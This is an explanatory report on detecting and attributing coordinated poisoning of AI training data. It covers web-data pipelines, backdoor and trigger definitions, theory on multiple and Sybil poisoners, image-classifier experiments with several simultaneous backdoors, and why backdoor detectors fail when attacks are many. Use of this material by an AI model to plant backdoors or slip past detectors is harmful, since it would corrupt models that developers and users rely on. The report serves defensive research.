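# Detecting coordinated poisoning of AI training data by several parties at once

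## Background: how training data is shared and poisoned

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how an AI model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from trillions of words, most of which come from websites, forums, encyclopedias, and code repositories where almost anyone can publish. Developers draw on the same sources, so one planted page can reach many models. One model can also take in material from many poisoners, who may be working together, competing, or unaware of one another. Determining which is the case is a problem of attribution, which *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists among the remaining research gaps.

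### From web page to model

Suppose someone published a web page in 2023 arguing that a planned dam would be safe. Whether a model learned from that page depended on a long series of selections, most of them automatic. The Olmo 3 models are a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data behind every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for most of the steps.

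First a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to fetch the page. Many developers leave this work to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, each roughly monthly crawl holds more than two billion pages, and at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. But the archive covers only a "very, very small" share of all web addresses, according to Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024).

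Common Crawl ranks sites partly by harmonic centrality to decide what to fetch. The score of a site v is the sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other sites u, where d(v,u) is the distance between the two in links, so a site scores well if it is a few clicks from many others. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to game than PageRank, an older score that link farms (groups of sites that exist to link to each other) can inflate. Outsiders can influence what Common Crawl fetches by publishing pages and links. Speakers of languages other than English can also propose addresses through a public list.

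Once the crawler has saved the page, nobody can edit the saved copy, because the archive's files are append-only. If the author changes the text, the new version appears as a separate capture in a later crawl, and an investigator can compare the two. Some datasets lack this protection because their publishers distribute a list of web addresses and each developer downloads the contents afresh. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that someone who buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive. The publisher can make such changes detectable by releasing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file has changed.

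Developers then filter the collected text. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, up to 31 December 2024. They removed 84.6% of these with simple rules against blocklisted addresses, texts of extreme length, too many symbols, heavy repetition, common spam phrases and languages other than English. Such rules catch sloppy spam, but they do not check whether a document's claims are true, such as a claim that a dam is safe.

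Of the 38.8 billion documents that remained, 67% were exact copies of others, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, which were found with a technique called MinHash that compares compact summaries of each text, left 9.8 billion. A last pass over long repeated passages left 9.7 billion, just under 4% of the starting collection.

Removing duplicates also removes evidence. If the dam's promoters put one article on 500 sites, the finished corpus may hold a single copy and no record of the other 499. *FineWeb2* (2025) likewise keeps one document per cluster of near-copies. Ettinger and colleagues keep the one with the latest crawl date, so its address may be that of a late copier instead of the first publisher. Counting the copies requires the raw archive, and even there copying is weak evidence of a campaign, because so much of the ordinary web consists of copies.

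A quality filter then sorts the remaining pages. For Olmo 3, this was a small classifier trained to distinguish favoured texts, including chatbot conversations and answers from a question-and-answer forum, from ordinary web text. The developers split the pages by topic and score into 480 groups, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times. A fluent page about the dam might therefore reach the model seven times, while a clumsy one might be dropped. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which draws on crawls up to October 2025, uses language models to score documents for factual accuracy, grammar and coherence. This may not help much against a false claim on an obscure subject, since a scoring model has little beyond its own training to check the claim against.

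In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole data mixture. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), most of them from web pages. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9% and Wikipedia 0.04%. Outsiders contribute to these sources too, by posting papers, uploading code or editing articles.

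The developers then ran a shorter stage called midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, produce 5.9% of it by rewriting Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. So a forum post can reach a model with almost none of its original wording left, which makes it harder to trace for any detector that compares texts.

The last stages of training turn a text predictor into an assistant. They are fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. NIST notes that developers may collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. These people are the outsiders who can add data at these stages. Hershkovitz considers the fine-tuning sets easier to influence than web text because they are smaller and narrower.

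### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can give a false answer about the dam even if the false claim was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering and use the pages they find, a process called retrieval. NIST distinguishes an attacker's ability to control training data from the ability to control the documents or web pages that a system reads at run time.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried the second route with a claim about himself. He put an article on his personal website about technology reporters who excel at competitive hot-dog eating and ranked himself first, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not, he writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took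 20 minutes*, which the Namibian Sun republished.

When a model repeats a false claim soon after its publication, the speed alone suggests retrieval, because new web pages take time to reach a model through training. Olmo 3's web data, for example, ended in December 2024, and the models came out late in 2025. If the claim surfaces months after publication, the timing no longer helps, and a tester has to ask the question again with web access switched off. If the answer persists, the model probably learned the claim in training. It may still also retrieve the claim when web access is on, since the same page can be in both an old crawl and current search results. The difference matters for attribution because a retrieved page has an address to look up, while a learned claim has no link to its source documents.

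### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and contamination

Researchers use the word "poisoning" in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some apply it only to tampering with data, while others also apply it to tampering with the training procedure, after which the attacker hands over a finished model. The review calls these data poisoning and model poisoning. This report covers data poisoning, where the attacker only supplies material and the developer does the training. For example, the dam's builder would be poisoning data by publishing hundreds of pages that call the dam safe so that future chatbots will repeat the claim.

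A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera whose software works normally until someone passes with a small sticker, and then labels that person a "safe object". The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the result the poisoner wants. If the software labels 90 of 100 people with stickers as safe objects, the rate is 90%.

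The poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that someone has poisoned, is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it refers to. A thousand planted pages would be about one in ten million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, but one in a hundred of a fine-tuning set with 100,000 examples. Even a tiny rate can be harmful, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the language model experiments described below.

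Contamination is the broader term, covering any steering or corrupt material in a corpus, whether or not anyone meant it to reach a model. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, describe an apparently unintended case, the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", which AI systems have preserved and reinforced. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that one of the people who first flagged the term guessed that software had misread a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". The researchers concluded that the phrase probably reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*.

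Some publishers mass-produce slanted or false pages to influence the output of language models, a practice that falls between the planted backdoor and the innocent scanning error. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, calls this practice grooming and distinguishes it from classical poisoning, which he limits to datasets that developers have curated. His examples include the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in a single year. Under the definition at the head of this section, grooming counts as poisoning when the publishers intend the pages to enter training data. But a propagandist may be writing for human readers even if crawlers collect the pages, and the text of a page seldom shows which audience the writer had in mind.

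### Five questions about a suspected campaign

The number of poisoners depends on whether one counts groups of websites, the firms that run them or the client that pays those firms. In an invented example, three groups of websites praise a dam: local news sites, engineering blogs and travel pages, each with its own page design. A public relations firm called North runs the news sites and the blogs, and another firm, South, runs the travel pages. A construction company pays both firms.

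In this report, North and South are operators because they run the sites, and the construction company is the sponsor because it orders or pays for the work. A party is a person or organisation that decides what data to add, however many accounts or websites it uses. The company is therefore a party if it dictates the articles, but if it only pays for good coverage and leaves the rest to the firms, the firms are the parties.

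The investigation divides into five questions. This is a working scheme and not a standard from the literature.

| Question | What the evidence has to establish | Answer in the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the corpus contaminated? | Steering or corrupt material is present | Yes |
| Which items belong together? | Some items share traits that unrelated pages would rarely share | Three sets of sites |
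| Did the parties coordinate? | They planned together, and a shared cause does not explain the likeness | Depends on what passed between the firms |
| Who operated them? | A particular person or organisation controlled the sites | Two firms |
| Who sponsored them? | Someone ordered or paid for the work | One company |

An analyst who sorts the pages by design will count three groups, one who learns who runs the sites will count two operators, and one who obtains the invoices will find one sponsor. All three are right, and their counts would conflict only if each analyst reported a number of "actors" without saying what it counted.

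Each question in the table is usually harder to answer than the one above it because it adds a claim and another innocent explanation to rule out. An analyst can show contamination just by finding the pages. Grouping them also requires ruling out chance and common tools, since thousands of unrelated sites may use the same commercial design. Showing coordination requires some sign of a joint plan, which public pages rarely contain. Naming an operator means tying the sites to a real person or firm, but a registration record may be false or belong to a reseller. The evidence of sponsorship is mainly in contracts, payments and messages, which outsiders see only by luck or legal compulsion. Evidence can also arrive out of order, and a leaked invoice might identify the sponsor before anyone has mapped the sites. Once the analyst knows that North runs both the news sites and the blogs, there is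 no coordination between them to prove, because they have the same operator.

The two firms, North and South, are coordinated if they agree on themes and publication dates. They are independent if they don't plan together, even though the same company pays them both. They are convergent if they work independently but their pages look alike because of a shared cause, such as rewriting the same agency reports or using the same language model.

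These definitions are hard to apply if the company sends both firms the same brief and tells neither about the other. North and South are then convergent, with the brief as their shared cause, but all the pages still come from a single plan. Anyone reporting a finding about coordination therefore has to specify whether it concerns the operators or the sponsor.

### Three families of clue

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who published it and how it entered the corpus. Common Crawl's index, also available through Hugging Face, records each capture's address, domain, language and fetch time. In the dam case, an investigator could also use domain registrations and hosting accounts. These clues come closest to identifying an operator, provided the records are genuine and the shared host does not also serve thousands of unrelated customers.

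A party's tactics are its choices about which subjects to push, which sites or forums to use, when to publish, and what change in the model to aim for. If the travel pages and the engineering blogs all stopped publishing for the same week and resumed with the same new argument, that would suggest a joint plan. But both firms could also have been responding to a public hearing, so the analyst has to compare their timing with that of pages unrelated to the dam.

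Statistical signatures are measurable regularities in the data or in the trained model, such as an unusual rate of shared phrases, a cluster of documents written in the same style, or a pattern in the model's internal activity when a trigger is present. Software can look for them across billions of documents, and they can remain after the addresses are gone. Signatures are most useful for finding contamination and grouping items. The investigator still needs a known example of North's work, or some record outside the corpus, to connect a group with the firm, because a signature contains no name.

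## What theory says about telling several poisoners apart

Computer scientists have proved several results about learning from data when some contributors are dishonest. Most concern how much these contributors can skew what the model learns, and few directly address how many of them there are. The results still matter for attribution because each depends on something the analyst has to know beforehand, such as which items came from the same source, and the proofs show what is lost without that knowledge.

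### Many corrupted contributors, one adversary

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) considers m parties who take turns sending training examples to one learner. At the start, an adversary picks k of them to corrupt. A number p between 0 and 1 limits how far each corrupted party may depart from honest data. With p = 0.5, roughly half of a corrupted party's data is still honest, and with p = 1 the adversary can send anything.

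Let µ be the probability that the finished model has some fault when nobody interferes. The fault might be a wrong answer to one particular test question. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, whatever the learning method, some adversary of this kind can raise the probability to about

µ^(1 − pk/m).

Suppose an adversary controls three of ten contributors and can falsify half of what each one sends. Then pk/m is 0.5 × 3/10 = 0.15, and the chance of a fault rises from 1% to 0.01^0.85, or about 2%. If the adversary can falsify everything those three send, the chance rises to about 4%. With full control of half the contributors, it rises to 10%.

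A case with two contributors shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the model goes wrong only if both contributors send an unlucky sample, and each does so one time in ten. Without an adversary, both are unlucky 1% of the time. An adversary who controls one contributor can make it send an unlucky sample every time. The model then goes wrong whenever the other contributor is unlucky, which is 10% of the time, or 0.01^(1/2). No adversary controlling only one contributor could do better. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), gives a larger bound, µ + (pk/m)(1 − µ). That would be about 50% in this case, so the earlier formula can't hold in general.

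The attack in the proof uses only correctly labelled examples that an honest party might also have sent, but the adversary chooses among them in a biased way. An inspector who checked the examples one at a time would therefore find nothing false. To detect the attack, the inspector would have to notice that the selection as a whole was skewed.

Attacks designed for a specific learner can do more harm than the theorem guarantees. The attack in the theorem amplifies a weakness that already exists, so a fault with zero probability stays at zero. The adversary must also be able to generate realistic data for all the parties, and the proof guarantees the result for at least one choice of k parties, not for every choice.

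The theorem's main limitation for attribution is that it assumes a single adversary directs all k contributors. Under the previous section's definitions, they are one party, so the theorem does not cover k poisoners with separate aims. The formula also depends on k only through pk/m, so it gives the same result for one contributor in ten who sends only false data as for two in ten who each send half-false data. In both cases, pk/m = 0.1 and the 1% risk rises to 1.6%.

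### Knowing which items share a source

Grouping items by source gives the analyst an advantage. Suppose that 10% of a forum's accounts are dishonest, and that honest posts about the dam are split evenly for and against. If every account has posted once and all the dishonest ones posted in favour, 55% of posts are favourable. The analyst can't tell which accounts are dishonest, because half of the honest accounts also posted in favour.

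Now suppose every account has posted 100 times. An honest account will usually have between 40 and 60 favourable posts, so an account with 100 stands out. Dishonest accounts can pass as honest only if they stay near 60, which raises the share of favourable posts on the forum from 50% to only 51%.

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) turned this intuition into a general bound. The learner estimates how often each possible item occurs, such as each word people might type after a given phrase. It receives a batch of s items from each source, and a share ε of the sources are dishonest. Honest sources may differ from the true frequencies by a distance of at most η. Both this distance and the learner's error are the sum of the absolute differences in frequency over all the items.

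They give an algorithm whose error is at most a constant times η + ε/√s. They also prove that no algorithm can get below 2η + ε/√(2s) more than half the time, even with unlimited sources. The square root appears because the normal range of an honest source's results shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, so a poisoner can distort its data less without standing out.

With 10% dishonest sources and honest sources that are all alike (η = 0), the lower bound on error is about 0.071 for one item per source and 0.0071 for 100 items per source. Knowing which items came from the same source therefore lowers the smallest achievable error tenfold in this case. Qiao and Valiant proved their algorithm's guarantee only when the share of dishonest sources (ε) is below 1/900, but the lower bound applies for any ε below one half.

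Most of the gain disappears if honest sources differ from one another. With η = 0.05, the floor for 100 items per source rises from 0.0071 to 0.107, and larger batches barely reduce it. On the forum, η = 0.05 would mean that every honest account leans between 47.5% and 52.5% in favour of the dam, and real people vary far more than that.

Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm estimates the combined frequency of every possible subset of items and then looks for a distribution that fits all the estimates. Twenty possible items have about a million subsets, and each additional item doubles that number. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) looks for faster algorithms, a problem Qiao and Valiant had left open.

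In this model, dishonest sources may choose their data together after seeing all the honest batches. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not they coordinate, so it can't be used to tell whether they did. The learner estimates the honest frequencies but doesn't identify the dishonest accounts.

### When honest data is a minority

If half or more of the sources are dishonest, no method can recover the truth from the data alone. The dishonest half can behave exactly as the honest half would if a different answer were true, so the data favour neither answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can still do in this situation.

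Suppose the web holds four equally large sets of reports on how much water leaks from the dam, centred on 2, 5, 9 and 14 litres per second. One set is honest, but the learner isn't told which. It can still return all four figures and guarantee that one is close to the truth. In list-decodable learning, as this is called, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. If a share α of the data is honest, the aim is a list of about 1/α answers, or at most some fixed power of 1/α.

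Such lists are possible because dishonest data that resembles the honest data can shift the answer only slightly, while dishonest data that differs sharply forms its own cluster, which the learner can report as a separate answer. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound that grows roughly as σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of the data that is honest. If a quarter of the data is honest, the bound is about 2σ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

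A few verified items can then identify the right answer on the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a few leak measurements by trusted engineers might be enough to choose among the four figures. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists so inaccurate that even the best entry, selected using trusted data, had a large error.

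An analyst can't tell the number of poisoners from the length of the list. North could have published all three false sets of leak reports, or three firms could have added to the same set. But the method can help identify which items belong together. Charikar and colleagues show that a learner can treat any one cluster as the "real" data and everything else as noise, so an analyst could search for the poisoners' clusters instead of the honest one. If each cluster makes up at least a share α of the data and the centres are about σ/√α apart, the learner can sort the items into clusters fairly accurately, even when the data also includes other adversarial items.

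That condition rules out a direct search of a whole web corpus. A party with 250 documents among Olmo 3's 9.7 billion has a share of about 2.6 in 100 million. Its cluster would have to lie roughly 6,000σ from the others, and a list of 1/α answers would have about 39 million entries. The method is useful only after the analyst narrows the corpus to a subject where the campaign supplied a sizeable part of the text.

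### One party with many accounts

The results so far assume that someone can count contributors, or at least that each contributor's items stay grouped. Suppose 1,000 accounts each post one comment in favour of the dam. North may have opened all of them, or 1,000 residents may have opened one each. If the comments, names and posting times would be the same either way, any method that uses only those records must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

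This is the Sybil problem, named after John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't stop one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. Most of the web has no such authority, and anyone can open another account or register another domain.

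The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues still holds under these conditions, but m and k now count accounts instead of people. One dishonest contributor among ten can raise a 1% risk to 1.6%. If that contributor opens eight more accounts and the learner treats all accounts alike, they control nine of 18 and can raise the risk to 10%. A developer who believes there are 18 separate contributors cannot calculate the real risk, because k is unknown.

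The guarantee for untrusted batches fails once half the accounts are fake. It weakens well before that if North spreads 100 posts over 100 accounts, because having only one post per account loses the tenfold gain from grouping. The forum could ignore accounts with fewer than 100 posts, but that would also exclude most of the residents.

List-decodable learning is less vulnerable to extra accounts, since its guarantee depends on the honest share of the items, α, and not on who posted them. Extra accounts do no harm unless they add posts, which lower α and make the list longer. To choose from the list, the learner needs some verified items, and somebody must know where those came from, but this means checking the origin of a few items instead of millions.

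### Groups that steer the same learner

Research on algorithmic collective action deals more directly with several parties at once. It studies groups that coordinate changes to their own data so that a system trained on it will treat them differently. The groups may have good reasons, but Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that the mathematics is related to that of data poisoning, since both involve altering data to steer a learner.

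Early work considered one group at a time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to any number of groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. They imagine a city whose software reads official statistics and forum discussions and recommends one climate measure for each neighbourhood. Residents of a waterfront district document chronic flooding and coordinate their forum posts so that the software will recommend rain gardens. Residents of other neighbourhoods do the same for shade trees or cooling centres.

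In the model, each group plants a signal, meaning some recognisable feature of its data, and wants the software to connect that signal with a target label such as "rain gardens". A group's success is the share of ordinary cases that would receive the target label if someone added the signal to them. For software that fits its training data perfectly, the result of Battiloro and colleagues reduces to

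success ≥ 1 − rd(1 − A)/a − o(A − a − b)/a.

Here a is the group's share of the population, A is the combined share of all the groups, and b is the share of other groups with the same target. The signal occurs in ordinary data with frequency r and in another group's altered data with frequency o, and d is how strongly ordinary data with the signal favours some other label. The first deduction is the resistance of ordinary data, and the second is competition from groups with different targets.

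The table shows the success that the formula guarantees for a group with 1% of the population when another group of the same size is present. In this example, the first group's signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, always with another label (d = 1).

| The other group | Guaranteed success of the original group |
|---|---|
| None | 90.1% |
| Same target | 90.2% |
| Different target, and 1% of its data carries the original group's signal | 89.2% |
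| Different target, same signal | No guarantee |

In the third row, the groups barely affect each other because their signals rarely meet. In the last row, the same signal is paired with two labels in equal amounts, and the deduction for competition reduces the guarantee to zero. These guarantees are lower limits, so a group may do better than the table shows.

The second row understates how much groups can help each other. According to *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), groups that plant the same label on the same features act as one group with their combined size. If the two groups in the example share a signal as well as a target, the formula for a single group with 2% of the population guarantees 95.1%. In another form of the Sybil problem, two groups of 1% that never met can contribute the same data and produce the same model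 as one group of 2% with a common plan, so the model's behaviour can't show whether anyone coordinated.

In the 2026 framework, a group succeeds at a given signal only if its data carries more weight than any other single source puts behind a competing label, with some margin for imperfect learning and limited samples. When groups of equal size attach different labels to the same features, none of them is guaranteed to succeed.

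Experiments also show that groups can interfere strongly with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict job categories from CVs. Two groups each planted a signal in some of the CVs and changed the labels on those CVs to the group's chosen category. In some cases, a group's success rate fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when the other group acted too. This can happen even if neither group knows about the other. In a separate test on film recommendations, the size of a group mattered more than how similar its members were.

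The strength of an effect is therefore a poor guide to the effort behind it. A planted association that shows up in a quarter of tests could come from one small poisoner, or from two larger ones whose efforts interfered with each other. If one of the two withdrew its data before the next model was trained, the other's influence could rise sharply even if it did nothing new.

Poor execution can weaken an effect as well. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds noise to the theory of several groups, to represent members who don't follow the plan exactly. Errors in the labels did more damage than other errors, and organisers may have to choose between a large, loose group and a small, well-coordinated one. An irregular pattern in the data could therefore come from a single plan that many people carried out badly, so it doesn't by itself indicate independent parties.

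Web publishers often have less control than these groups, because they can change what a page contains but not the label a developer gives it. Battiloro and colleagues cover this case with a weaker bound, which divides the deduction for competition by the lowest probability of the target label in ordinary data. If that probability is 5%, the deduction is 20 times as large.

The theory also assumes that all the groups act on one dataset at the same time. Sanderson and colleagues caution that its results do not directly transfer to attackers who poison different stages of training, such as the example answers and the preference ratings.

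### What web corpora lack

Anyone applying these results to a web archive would first need to decide what counts as a source. Treating each domain as a source would merge honest writers with dishonest ones on a blogging platform, which may host thousands of unrelated writers under one domain. It would also split a firm like North, which may run hundreds of domains, into hundreds of sources. Removing duplicates can make sources even harder to identify, because the first publisher's address may be lost.

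The theorem on untrusted batches also assumes that honest sources resemble one another and that their items are independent. A travel site and an engineering journal differ in almost everything they publish, so η is large from the start. Independence fails because much of the web is copied. If 50 local newspapers reprint the same 100 favourable agency articles about the dam, each looks like the account with 100 favourable posts out of 100, although none is dishonest. The newspapers are convergent, but a method that assumes independence would flag them all.

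Contamination is also uneven. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that research on robust statistics has typically assumed the same rate of corruption throughout the data. Suppose that 400 of the 500 pages about the dam in Olmo 3's corpus came from the campaign. The poisoning rate would be about four in 100 million for the whole corpus, but 80% for pages about the dam. Because honest pages about the dam would be a minority, the learner could at best produce a list of possible answers to questions about it.

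Choosing from that list takes verified data, which is easier to get on some subjects than others. Engineers can measure a leak and publish the readings under their own names. But if the dispute is over whether the dam is worth its cost, there may be no sample that all sides accept as honest, and then the learner has no neutral way to choose. Even where verified data exists, it can be used to identify the right answer but not the people behind the wrong ones. The traceback methods described later try to find those people by working backwards from a model's output to its contributors.

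## Experiments on image classifiers: several backdoors and the detectors that miss them

The formula for several collectives implies that two groups can plant signals in the same data and barely disturb each other unless their signals overlap. Researchers have tested similar situations on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed set, such as "bird" or "truck". They can train many such models and measure how often each planted trigger works. The same experiments also test how detectors designed for a single backdoor perform when there are several.

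### Ten triggers in one dataset

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024, revised 2025), Li, He and colleagues used ten kinds of trigger from earlier research. Some alter a small patch of the picture, some add a faint pattern across all of it, and some alter each picture differently. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The researchers poisoned between 0.2% and 10% of these pictures, divided equally among the triggers.

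In what they call parallel poisoning, each trigger goes into its own set of pictures, as if ten poisoners had worked separately. They compared three ways of changing the labels. With a shared target, all poisoned pictures get the same label. With shifted labels, each picture gets the label of the next class in the list, so a cat is labeled as a deer and a deer as a dog. With random targets, the triggers have no common target. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the ten triggers and four network designs.

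| Share of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Pictures per trigger | Shared target | Shifted labels | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

At the highest poisoning rate, the triggers barely interfered with one another. When all ten were present in ResNet-18, one of the network designs, and shared a target, they succeeded 97.95% of the time on average, compared with 97.96% when each was alone at the same overall poisoning rate. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 92.88% with ten triggers and 93.11% with one. A developer who checked only ordinary pictures would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

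At low poisoning rates, triggers differed widely in ways the averages don't show. With ten pictures per trigger and a shared target, the strongest trigger worked 90% of the time and the two weakest less than 3%.

Two of the triggers were a checkerboard patch and a slightly altered version of it. Both worked almost every time with a shared target, but with random targets their success rates fell to 52% and 42%. These add up to about 93%, as one would expect if the model couldn't distinguish the patches and split its outputs between their two labels. Li and colleagues say only that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns. The results for shifted labels support the more specific explanation, because both patches then have the same target label, and each succeeded about 93% of the time. The random-target case is therefore close to the theoretical one in which two groups attach different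 labels to one signal.

The triggers coexisted less well on larger pictures. In a test on 20 classes from ImageNet, a bigger image collection, five triggers shared a target and the poisoning rate was 10%. Four of the triggers averaged 85% or more, but the fifth reached only 31%.

### Triggers that overwrite or activate each other

Poisoners may also act one after another, for example when a company downloads a poisoned model and trains it further on data that someone else has poisoned. Li and colleagues simulated this by introducing a new trigger every ten epochs (passes through the training data). A single-pixel trigger worked 92% of the time at first, 41% after they introduced the next trigger and 2% after another, an effect they call overwriting. Someone testing the final model would find almost no sign of the earliest poisoner, even if that poisoner's pictures were still in an archive.

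Some triggers became effective again after weakening. The checkerboard patch's success rate had dropped to 45%, but training on a different trigger brought it back to 100%. Li and colleagues call this cross-activation and suspect that it happens when triggers have similar pixel patterns. For the two most similar triggers in this test, one activated the other's backdoor 94% of the time, and the reverse worked 79% of the time. A model that responds to two triggers may therefore have been poisoned only once.

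They also combined four triggers in each poisoned picture, a method they call hybrid poisoning and associate with poisoners who collude. The combination worked more than 90% of the time. One of the four triggers, shown alone, worked 97% of the time early in training but only 53% at the end. Midway through training, the model also responded to two triggers that were not part of the combination, so an investigator who tested it then could have reported two backdoors that nobody had planted. This effect later disappeared.

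### Attacks that help or hinder each other

A second team planted up to seven backdoors at once and tested whether existing defences could remove them. The study appeared as a preprint, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024), and in a longer conference version with the same title (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The team used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the dataset, and six on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, poisoning about 10%.

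On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average when each was used alone and 81% when all were used together. On GTSRB, the average rose from 74% to 89%, mostly because of one attack that used a single-pixel trigger. Its success rate was 1% alone and 93% with the other attacks present. On CIFAR-10, the same attack's success rate fell from 67% to 35% when the others were added.

Alex and colleagues suggested in the preprint that another attack, a small patch in the same corner of the picture, had made the GTSRB model sensitive to that corner. The success rates fit a close link between the two attacks. The patch also succeeded 93% of the time, and under most of the defences that failed to stop the attacks, their success rates stayed within about one percentage point of each other.

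But cross-activation may be a simpler explanation. If both attacks had the same target label, the model could have treated the pixel as an incomplete patch. According to the preprint, all the attacks had different targets, which would rule this out. In the 2025 version, however, Alex and colleagues state that they drew the targets at random with replacement, so two attacks could have shared one.

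An earlier experiment found much stronger interference. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, simulated attackers who each supplied an equal share of a common pool of pictures and poisoned 20% of that share. On CIFAR-10, a lone attacker succeeded 85% of the time. With two attackers, the success rates were 45% and 49%, and with five, none exceeded 18%. When one of the five doubled its poisoning rate, its success rate rose to 53% and no other attacker exceeded 10%. When all five raised their poisoning rates to 90%, none succeeded more than 8% of the time.

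Dilution doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Li and colleagues. Attackers supplied 60% of the pool, and each of the five poisoned 2.4% of all the pictures, more than twice the 1% per trigger at which Li and colleagues' ten triggers coexisted. All five attackers also had the same target, "bird". The results may differ because every attacker here used the same kind of trigger, randomly coloured pixels scattered across the picture, while Li and colleagues used ten different kinds, but neither study isolates the cause.

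As in the theory of several groups, the strength of an effect is a poor guide to its cause. In these experiments, a success rate near 50% could result from two attackers with the same target, two similar triggers with different targets, or one component of a combined trigger.

### How the older detectors work, and where they break

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, examines a trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class. Making every picture look like a "truck" usually takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a trigger for "truck". Neural Cleanse therefore flags a class if its patch is much smaller than the median across classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) explain in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that methods which compare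 classes in this way need enough clean classes to show what is normal.

The made-up patch sizes below show how this comparison fails. The "typical distance" is the median distance of the ten sizes from their median.

| Attacked classes | Patch size for each class, in pixels | Median | Typical distance | Smallest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 97.5 | 12.5 | 6.6 typical distances below the median |
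| 7 of 10 | 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 90, 100, 110 | 17 | 4 | 1.75 typical distances below the median |

An analyst who flags any class more than three typical distances below the median will catch the attacked class in the first row. In the second row, the attacked classes are the norm, so none of them is flagged. The three clean classes are now unusual, but Neural Cleanse does not flag them because their patches are unusually large, not unusually small.

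In the tests by Alex and colleagues, Neural Cleanse removed nothing on either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB when all the attacks were present. They attribute this to the shifted median and report that they verified the explanation experimentally. However, it can't explain the failure on GTSRB. Six attacks could affect at most six of the 43 classes, so the median patch would still belong to a clean class or lie very close to one. Neural Cleanse had stopped four of the six attacks on GTSRB when each was present alone, and it remains unclear why it missed those four when all six were present.

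Activation Clustering runs every training picture through the trained network and records the last layer's outputs, called activations. It uses these to divide the pictures with each label into two clusters and, if the clusters are clearly separate, removes the smaller one. This makes sense if the pictures labelled "truck" consist of real trucks and one batch of poisoned pictures. If two poisoners chose "truck", there are three groups, and dividing them into two clusters may leave one poisoned batch among the real trucks. The clusters may also be too poorly separated for the method to remove anything.

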